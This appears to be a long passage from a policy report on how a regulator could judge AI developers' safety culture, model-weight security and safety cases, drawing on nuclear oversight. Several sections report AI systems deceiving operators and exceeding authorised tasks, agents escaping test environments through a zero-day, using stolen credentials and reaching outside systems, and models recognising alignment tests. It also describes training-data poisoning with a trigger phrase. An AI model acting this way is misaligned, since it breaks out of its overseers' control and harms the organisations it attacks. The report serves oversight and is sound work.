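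These effects are modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that about 62% of the sites with below-average survey scores had more shutdowns than average, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. A regulator could reasonably use such a survey to decide where to send inspectors, but it would make many mistakes if it granted or refused licences based on the scores.

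Together, nine aspects of culture appeared to explain between 10% and 43% of the differences between sites in most measures from the same year. These figures include the standard correction for the fact that nine variables can fit 63 sites partly by luck. Without it, the range was 23% to 52%.

Some of the performance measures also depend on inspectors' opinions. An inspector who already thinks a plant has a poor culture may be quicker to label a finding as cultural, which would create a correlation with the staff's view. This bias is a less likely explanation for the results on shutdowns and chemical impurities, which were both related to the survey scores in both years. But the study cannot show that poor culture caused the problems, since running a badly maintained plant could also make employees lose faith in their managers.

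The rate of workplace injuries had no significant relationship with the overall score. A company may enforce helmet rules well and still neglect the reactor. Similarly, an AI developer could have excellent rules on harassment and data privacy while ignoring signs that a model deceives its operators.

Morrow and colleagues report that earlier reviews of research, mostly on injuries in other industries, found average correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 in size. But *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of one nuclear plant, found that a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups of employees that the researchers expected to differ.

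### Indicators for an AI developer

An AI regulator could use all of these methods, but it would need different records from the maintenance logs and control-room procedures that a power company has. Most of the useful evidence at an AI developer would concern launches, incidents and the people who test models.

| Indicator | What an inspector could request | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Written authority and minutes of recent launch meetings | The person with the authority may be afraid to use it |
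| How often they use it | Every request for a delay, with its outcome and length | A company that finds faults early may need few late delays |
| Whether safety staff stay | Departure rates for safety teams and comparable technical teams, with exit interviews | Safety staff may leave for better-paid jobs |
| How fast the company reports incidents | Times from the first log entry to each later report | A company that looks harder will find more incidents |
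| Whether the company punishes dissent | Later pay, promotion and dismissal of people who raised concerns | Some dissenters may also have broken reasonable rules |

Several events in 2026 show how difficult these indicators are to read from outside a company.

### When a company holds back a model

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

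OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that somebody there can stop a release, and that the company will give up a planned product after a bad test result. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons alone. An inspector would want to know who proposed the decision, who argued against it, and whether engineers kept using the model inside the company.

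Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, before the main training run. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a reason to doubt its benefit to the world, but a culture assessor would be more interested in what Anthropic gave up. The company gave up six weeks in a race with its rivals if its computers, data and staff were ready in November, but very little if the computers would not have been ready until January. Internal schedules from before the announcement would show which was true.

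Executives announced or explained both decisions, so the decisions show little about whether a junior tester can delay a launch. To find out, an inspector would need a list of every delay employees requested, including those that managers refused. An empty list would be worrying at a company that releases several models a year.

### When safety staff leave or object

Within days of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

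The researchers gave a different account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside assessor OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, likewise reports that the researchers allege they were punished for being outspoken, while the company alleges they mishandled information.

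The public cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared. An inspector could read the investigation file and check whether the policy was as clear as the company claims. The inspector could also check how OpenAI had treated employees who shared similar material for other purposes, such as a sales meeting. If those employees received a warning while the safety researchers lost their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more credible.

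Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their case had already discouraged open disagreement. Nuclear inspectors treat this effect as a separate problem. The documents the NRC requests include minutes of meetings about how to limit any "chilling effects from disciplinary actions". An AI regulator could ask OpenAI what it did to reassure the remaining safety staff, then survey them anonymously.

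Jan Leike, who had helped lead an OpenAI safety team that the company reportedly disbanded, wrote after leaving in 2024 that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then set up a safety committee that included chief executive Sam Altman and several other executives (IT Brew, *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, 2024). Executives who want to launch a product are poorly placed to act as an independent check on its launch.

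Leike's stated reason for leaving is more informative than his departure. In a safety team of 40 people with a normal turnover of 10% a year, four would leave in a typical year, and eight or more would leave by chance in about 4% of years. A regulator watching five such companies would see departures at least double at one or more of them about once every five years, even if nothing was wrong. Exit interviews by someone outside the company could help show whether people left for an attractive job offer or because they had lost trust in the company.

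Employees who stay may also have serious doubts. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

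A news report that many employees at an AI company are worried about safety could be a sign of either a good or a bad safety culture. Employees who recognise a danger and argue about it are showing what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a questioning attitude. But if they talk to journalists because managers ignore them, the company has a problem. "Many" is also too vague for a regulator. An anonymous survey could establish how many employees share the concern, whether they work close to the models, and whether they have raised it internally.

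### How quickly incidents become known

The incident that METR investigated became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August with questions about this and other incidents, and OpenAI answered three weeks later.

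Casar called OpenAI's answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). His letter also criticised OpenAI's security practices. In its defence, OpenAI could point to its technical presentation at a security conference and to METR's detailed report, published in late August. A company trying to hide the incident would be unlikely to invite an outside assessor to investigate it.

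Both accounts leave out how long the information took to travel within OpenAI. An inspector could use the logs to establish when the agents escaped, when somebody noticed, when that person told a manager, and when the company told Hugging Face. If a tester noticed on Monday but waited until Friday to tell anyone, the inspector would ask why. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's deadlines for reporting incidents to the state help only when an incident meets the legal definition and somebody in the company recognises it.

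### Whistleblowers and the European code

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator which meeting or document to ask for. The number of complaints they make may also reflect how well the company's own channels work. In the NRC's data for 2010, staff and contractors made between 1 and 66 safety complaints per site. Morrow and colleagues found more complaints at sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude, with correlations of −0.41 that year and −0.48 the next. They suggest that employees go to the regulator when they have less confidence in the company's own process. If there are no complaints at all, the result is harder to interpret, because frightened employees may not complain to anyone.

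California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees who work on assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who find a problem have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

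The list of protected recipients also leaves out private assessors. An employee whose employer objected to a conversation with METR might have no claim under this part of SB 53, whatever the conversation was about. Legislators could fix this by protecting good-faith communication with any assessor that the developer has hired or the regulator has approved. The developer could still prohibit the release of model weights or other dangerous details.

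Companies' own policies are a weaker safeguard. In a letter to OpenAI, Sen. Schatz and other senators noted that the company requires its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI follows the same practices.

In Europe, the Code of Practice asks its signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its examples of signs of such a culture resemble the NRC's: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Other examples are anonymous surveys showing that employees know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so, yearly reminders to workers about the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against those who give authorities information about systemic risks.

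This list is useful, but the Code offers it only as examples, so a signatory could publish its whistleblower policy, have executives give a talk about the safety framework, and never run a survey. The European Commission's AI Office could request survey questions, response rates and results for each department. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, so the AI Office can check a company's account against their reports.

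### Published ratings

Outside groups already grade developers. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, had experts rate seven companies on 33 indicators for the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−.

Such ratings press companies to publish policies, and a regulator can use them to find gaps in what a developer has disclosed. They are much weaker evidence about culture, because the raters rely mainly on public documents and voluntary questionnaires. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Fifteen months later, three of its former researchers accused it of punishing them for putting safety first. Raters could read the policy, but only someone with access to OpenAI's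 files and staff could check how the company behaved.

### Objections to regulating culture

Some critics consider culture too vague to regulate, and they have a point. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and that companies with different cultures may be equally safe. A regulator would therefore have no sound basis for choosing a pass mark if developers had to achieve sufficiently high scores, as Wasil and colleagues suggest they might. Officials who disliked a company could also call its culture weak, and the company would find this hard to dispute.

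A regulator can avoid much of the difficulty of judging a company's attitudes by making rules about its conduct. It can forbid retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns, require a named person with the power to stop a launch, and require a record of every request to delay one. An inspector can check whether the company has followed these rules, and a court can review the inspector's finding. The regulator could then use broader judgments about attitudes to decide how closely to check the company's technical evidence, giving written reasons that refer to specific events.

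Gaming is a more serious concern. The nuclear workers in the 2010 survey had little reason to think their answers would close their plant. At an AI developer waiting for approval, employees who own shares could lose a lot of money by answering honestly, and managers could coach them. Some questions are also too easy to answer favourably. In the nuclear survey, scores on statements about the respondent's own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relationship to performance.

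The correlations from that survey might therefore shrink or disappear once a licence depended on the score. A regulator would do better to use surveys to choose departments for closer inspection, and to give more weight to records that people created before they knew an inspector would read them. A company could still stage a few trivial delays to make its testers appear to have power. The pretence would be harder to keep up if inspectors asked how long each delay lasted, what it cost and whether the testers had wanted a longer one.

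The shortage of companies is the hardest problem to solve. A study would need about 55 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one between safety culture and reactor shutdowns. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which Morrow and colleagues cite, found results in the expected direction but had too few sites to rule out chance.

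Researchers could compare teams within companies instead. Dov Zohar's 2000 study of a single manufacturing company found that work groups' views of how seriously their supervisors took safety predicted minor injuries over the following five months. Six AI developers might have 60 or more teams that train, test or deploy models. Minor incidents, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or a filter failing to run, happen far more often than disasters, so researchers would have enough of them to count.

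A study would have to take its incident counts from automatic logs. If it relied on employees' reports, teams that felt safe admitting mistakes would appear to have the most incidents, and the study could conclude that good culture makes AI more dangerous. Even a reliable result would cover only minor incidents, and a team that rarely makes small mistakes might still miss the signs of a catastrophic one.

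## How can a regulator check that a model will not be stolen or tampered with?

A thief who copied Larkfield's weights could run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Any control argument in the safety case would then fail, however well the safeguards had done in tests. An inability argument would be weakened less, but the thief could train the model further and might eventually teach it to do things it could not do before.

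Running a stolen model is cheap compared with building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, and puts the cost of running such models at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Tampering can undermine the evidence in a safety case without anyone noticing. Suppose an intruder adds examples to Larkfield's training data that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase will find nothing wrong, so the safety case will contain accurately reported test results but a false conclusion. An intruder could also alter the test logs or replace the weights after testing.

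### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and sending in armed intruders. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sample measures |
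|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, joint authorisation of sensitive actions, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
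| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

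The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A regulator could use RAND's levels as a common vocabulary, but it would have to write its own requirements, because RAND offers its lists as guidance, not a complete standard. The levels deal with theft, so a company could reach SL3 without showing that nobody had poisoned its training data.

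Attackers can obtain much of a model's ability without copying the weights. In September 2026 three US agencies said that Chinese AI companies were using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee could also leak some training methods in a brief conversation.

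### What developers claim and what outsiders have confirmed

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

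An outsider cannot count the people who are able to read the weights, so the objection to the exact rating is fair. But Anthropic had already conceded the more important point in its August risk report, that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. Its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). Anthropic added that no leading developer met that standard.

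A regulator cannot check that a model is secure from developers' published policies alone, because these are only statements of intent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended security in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do.

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, focusing on the buildings, hardware and staff that a company has to plan years ahead. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap shows how uncertain that timetable is. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure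 how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need.

Each developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice sets its own security goal rather than having to meet a fixed level. The goal must name the attackers the developer means to stop, including insiders, outside attackers other than states, and any others it expects. The Code also lists security measures, such as an inventory of every device that stores the model's weights, background checks on people who could read or change the weights, and independent security reviews. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends. Because the developer judges which attackers to expect, it might leave out the most capable states and still meet its goal. The AI Office would have good grounds to question such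 a goal from a leading developer.

### How inspectors can check a claim

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under the strictest system it proposes for AI, a developer would register its model, assess itself and submit a security plan. Government staff would review the plan, inspect the company in person and run their own attack exercises. They could suspend the company's operations if it failed to comply.

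Inspectors would need to know where every copy of the weights is and who can read or change it. Larkfield's list of people with access was badly wrong, and its list of copies may be just as unreliable. *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and model weights, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Someone could steal a forgotten copy without getting past the protection around the main one, so inspectors should search the company's systems themselves for files of the right size. They can also ask an engineer to try to copy the weights, and see what stops the attempt.

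Inspectors can detect tampering by computing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one number in the file. They record the hash of the model that the testers examined, then compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers after launch. Proving that this file produces the answers customers receive is harder. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Neither check would reveal poisoned training data, because the damage would already be in the weights when inspectors computed the first hash. Inspectors would need records of who added which data and who approved it.

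Staff vetting should cover everyone who could reach the weights, including contractors and data centre workers. Inspectors can check whether the company finished background checks before granting access and cancelled access when people left. But a company cannot see what an intelligence agency knows about an applicant. Mitch and colleagues suggest opening government vetting programmes to AI developers. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that the companies have begun hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

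A supply-chain review extends these checks to the firms whose software, equipment and services a developer uses. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken customers' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, without breaking into OpenAI itself. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. Nobody took any weights, but The Next Web reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable.

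An inspector would learn a good deal from the records of that incident. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic's own monitoring had failed to detect the intrusion. The company learned of it from an outside tip and then contained the problem within 90 minutes. In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) counted the theft or malicious modification of weights as a critical safety incident. A regulator should also collect near misses like this one, because it would otherwise learn little about a company's defences until somebody had stolen a model.

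### What a passed attack exercise shows

In an authorised attack exercise, specialists try to steal the weights with the consent of the company's leaders. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. The exercise also tests what a dishonest employee could do. The team could try to steal a dummy file of the same size, so that the real weights never move. Inspectors would record how far the attackers got and how long the defenders took to notice.

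If the team succeeds, the regulator learns of a route that a real thief could use, but a failure shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. Ten independent exercises without a theft would rule out only a success rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Even an attacker with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

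These figures apply only to attackers like the test team. A hostile state can save up zero-days, alter equipment before delivery, threaten an employee's family or plant a spy who works at the company for years. No authorised team is allowed to do all of that. The public record of incidents is also incomplete. Many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Government hackers could make the exercises more realistic because they know some methods that private testers don't. Even so, passing an exercise is good evidence for SL3 but weak evidence for SL4 or SL5.

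At the higher levels, a regulator would have to rely more on the system's design and look for barriers that work even if an attacker exploits an unknown flaw. One example is a limit on how fast data can leave. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and get in the way of legitimate work.

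### Insiders, human and artificial

An engineer with permission to use the weights could steal them without breaking in. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The main protections are to give fewer people access, require a second person's consent for sensitive actions, and have staff work with the model through software that cannot export the weights.

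AI agents that write code and run experiments inside a developer are insiders too. They may have passwords and permission to change important systems, and an outsider might manipulate them with instructions hidden in a document. Background checks don't work on agents, and the nearest equivalent is an alignment test, which the agent may recognise. A dishonest employee is usually an isolated case, but a fault in a model is present in every copy the company runs.

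Agents have already got past barriers that their developers trusted. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from their test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from an outside company's misconfigured test environment and gained access to three organisations' systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review old records. An agent could use the same skills to attack the servers that hold its developer's model weights.

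A regulator could require each AI agent to have its own account, only the permissions its task needs, and a log that it cannot edit. It could also require a person's consent for any action involving the weights. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and by other AI systems. Inspectors would have to test that search, for example by planting suspicious entries, because the searching AI may have the same blind spots as the agents it monitors.

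### When secrecy hides safety problems

Tight security can make a model less safe. If only a dozen people are allowed to know what a new model does, it is less likely that anyone will notice it deceiving its users. A manager can also suppress an awkward finding by calling it sensitive. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an alleged breach of confidence is real or a pretext.

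A company can avoid much of this conflict by separating permission to copy a model from permission to examine it. Hardly anyone needs to copy the weights, but hundreds of employees could query the model and read its test results through a monitored system. They could also have a secure way to take concerns to the regulator, regardless of their confidentiality agreements. Anthropic shares its full roadmap with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version. Its staff can therefore object if the security plans look weak, although any of them could also leak those plans.

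*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors review a company's confidential information and publish their conclusions for people outside the company. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so the published conclusions should state which systems and records the company refused to show the auditor.

### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes it pointless to guard individual copies against theft. But nobody can recall those copies if the regulator later withdraws its approval, and the same is true of leaked weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

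A developer that plans to publish its model's weights cannot base its safety case on filters or monitoring, because users can remove them. It would have to show that the model is safe even after someone has deliberately trained it to be dangerous. A criminal could still tamper with the model and offer the poisoned version under the original name, so the developer can publish the fingerprint of the genuine file for users to check their downloads against.

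Under the Code of Practice, a company's security duty for a model ends once the model's weights are public. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. Guarding a model closely makes little sense if thieves can download a better one for free, but the exemption means that one company's decision to publish can relax its competitors' duties. A regulator using such a rule should compare dangerous abilities separately, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at biology.

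### The regulator's own security

A regulator would hold security plans, test results and lists of unrepaired flaws from every developer it supervised. A spy who broke into the regulator could learn how to attack all of those developers. Governments have lost comparable secrets before. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security, and cites the 2017 leak of CIA hacking tools.

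The regulator's own testing could also cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, so the model did not have to escape from the test.

A regulator should meet the security level it demands of developers. Its budget would have to cover vetted staff, access logs, attack exercises by outsiders and secure facilities. It can also hold less material worth stealing. Inspectors could test models and read the most sensitive documents at the developer's own site, and take away only their findings and digital fingerprints of the files. They would then depend on the developer's equipment, so they should bring their own test questions and confirm that the model they test is the one in the application. If the regulator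 did not take such precautions, a developer would have a legitimate security reason to withhold evidence that the regulator needs.

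## How can technical and organisational evidence be combined into one decision?

Larkfield sent its regulator a safety case for the model and a separate file about the company. The regulator has to judge them together, because Larkfield's own staff ran most of the tests, chose which results to include and wrote the argument. If its testers have learned not to report bad news, every claim in the safety case becomes less credible, including technical claims about biology or hacking.

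### Why a poor culture weakens every claim

A careless company can make several safeguards fail together. Suppose a model has a filter on its answers, software that monitors users, and checks on who can open an account, each of which fails against 1% of serious attacks. If the failures were independent, all three would fail against one attack in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of developers are careless, and each of their safeguards fails 10% of the time. At the other developers, each safeguard fails about 0.5% of the time. The average failure rate is still 1%, but all three safeguards now fail together about once in 20,000 attacks, which is fifty times as often. Almost all of these failures happen at the careless companies. (These figures are invented.)

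Safeguards back each other up, whereas many claims in a safety case must all be true. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls these "alternative" and "complementary" arguments respectively. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a complementary argument with seven parts, taken from a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reviewer had to be 99.3% confident in each part, assuming the parts were independent.

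Suppose the reviewer then learns that managers discouraged testers from reporting failures, and is now only 95% confident in each of the seven parts. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole falls to about 70%. If the doubts all concern one fault that would invalidate all seven parts, such as missing test results, confidence stays near 95%. Assuming independence can therefore make a chain of claims look too weak, although it makes backup safeguards look too reliable. A regulator has to find out where the doubts come from before it combines them.

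Adding reviewers does not always help. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, exploded during a test. Engineers had overlooked a simple balance of forces when designing it and again in four reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had an independent 20% chance of missing the mistake, all four would miss it only about once in 600, so the reviewers may well have shared an assumption.

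Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, discusses the magnet as background to a larger dispute over whether the collider could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. All five members of the group that CERN set up to assess the danger came from CERN's own theory division. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists did research there, so disinterested experts were scarce. Johnson suggests that a court unable to check the physics should look at the organisation's culture, its internal politics and the career stakes of the people vouching for safety, and should put more trust in simple arguments, which leave less room for biased judgment. An AI regulator faces much the same problem when only the developer's staff know a new model well.

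### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. If Larkfield's safety case is sound, the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year. If it is unsound, perhaps because the tests missed a dangerous ability, the risk is 1 in 100 a year. After reading the case and inspecting the company, reviewers are 95% confident that it is sound.

Confidence in an argument is different from the risk that the argument predicts. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20. The regulator needs to combine the forecast with the forecaster's record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula:

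P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. For Larkfield, this gives (0.00001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05), or about 5.1 in 10,000. This is about fifty times the risk stated in the safety case, and about 98% of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong.

If there is a 2% chance a year that somebody steals the weights, and a 1 in 100 chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, theft adds 2 in 10,000 to the total yearly risk. Adding the risk from theft to the other risk is reasonable even if the two are related, because the sum only slightly overcounts cases in which both happen.

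| What the regulator believes | Risk per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|
| The safety case is certainly sound | 1 |
| 99.9% confidence that it is sound | 2 |
| 95% confidence | 51 |
| 95% confidence, plus a 2% chance of theft | 71 |
| 80% confidence, plus a 10% chance of theft | 301 |

The last row shows what might happen if inspectors found that Larkfield was careless in general. They would trust the safety case less and also think a theft more likely.

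A regulator would find it hard to justify 99.9% confidence in a safety case. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Safety cases for advanced AI use newer methods than most biomedical research, and the people who write them usually want a particular answer.

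Doubt about an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 should raise the estimate, because the true risk can be much further above that figure than below it. If the estimate were moderate, the doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. A fair objection to the calculation is that nobody knows the risk if the case is unsound. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total before theft would be only about 1.5 in 100,000.

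A regulator can use that sensitivity. Suppose it limits Larkfield to a few hundred vetted customers, and this cuts the risk from an unsound case to 1 in 10,000. The restriction would reduce the total risk as much as raising confidence from 95% to more than 99.9%. It would not reduce the risk from theft, because a thief could ignore it.

A second argument can also help if it is independent of the first. If an outside assessor makes its own argument, also with a 5% chance of being unsound, both would be unsound only 0.25% of the time. The risk before theft would fall from 51 to about 3.5 in 100,000. But if the assessor relies on Larkfield's data, its argument might be unsound in half the cases where Larkfield's is, and the risk would fall only to about 26 in 100,000.

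### Four ways to combine the evidence

A developer could put organisational claims inside the safety case. Larkfield would support its claim that tests found no dangerous ability by adding that testers were free to report failures and that nobody removed results, with logs and interviews as evidence. The proposal from Wasil and colleagues leaves room for this. The reviewer can then see which technical claims depend on the company's conduct. However, a company with a poor culture would be writing the account of that culture itself. The claims about culture may also be a small part of a long document, although doubts about them should affect how the reviewer reads all of it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because they are hard to write and review well, and a longer one would be harder.

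A regulator could set separate minimum standards for the model, security and culture, and require an applicant to meet all three, so that strength in one area could not make up for weakness in another. This approach suits security, where the regulator can require defences against a named class of attacker, better than culture, where nobody has established a valid pass mark. The regulator might also ignore the connection between culture and the technical file, reading the file the same way whether a company had passed on culture barely or easily.

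A weighted score is the simplest design to administer and the most dangerous. Suppose model tests count for 60% of the score, culture for 20% and security for 20%, and the pass mark is 70. Pike, an invented developer, scores 95 for its tests, 70 for culture and 20 for security. Its total is 57 + 14 + 4 = 75, so it passes. It would still pass with a security score of zero, because its total would be 71. Gaining five points on tests would make up for losing 15 on security, although better test results do nothing to protect the model's weights. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would fail any company with a security score of zero. It would also fail Pike, with about 65, but Pike would pass if it raised its security score to only 30.

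Finally, a regulator could use its findings about the company to decide how much proof, inspection or restriction to require. A developer with a good record would submit its own tests and have an outside assessor repeat the most important ones, while one that had hidden a bad result would have to let outsiders design and run the tests. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software already require more rigorous safety work for more dangerous products. Under this approach, the regulator would also require more rigorous work from less reliable companies.

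### How American nuclear inspectors raise their response

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has used a graded system since 2000. Inspectors rate each problem they find as green, white, yellow or red, from least to most significant for safety. They rate performance indicators, such as equipment failures, on the same scale. The NRC uses these ratings to place every reactor in one of five columns, each with a set response. The table is based on the current rules in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

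| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green ratings, or white findings that the owner identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Other white ratings | Extra inspection of how the owner explained and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One yellow rating | Wider inspection; the NRC may request an independent assessment of safety culture if the owner overlooked a cultural cause |
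| 4 | Several yellow ratings or one red | Broad inspection, an outside culture assessment and written commitments; possibly an order to shut down |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will operate safely | Order to shut down |

An earlier NRC programme scored plants but did little with the scores. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the programme rated each reactor about once every two years, and a poor score could put a plant on a watch list. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on that list for nearly eight of the programme's last ten years. The current system updates ratings every three months, and a worse rating automatically leads to more inspection.

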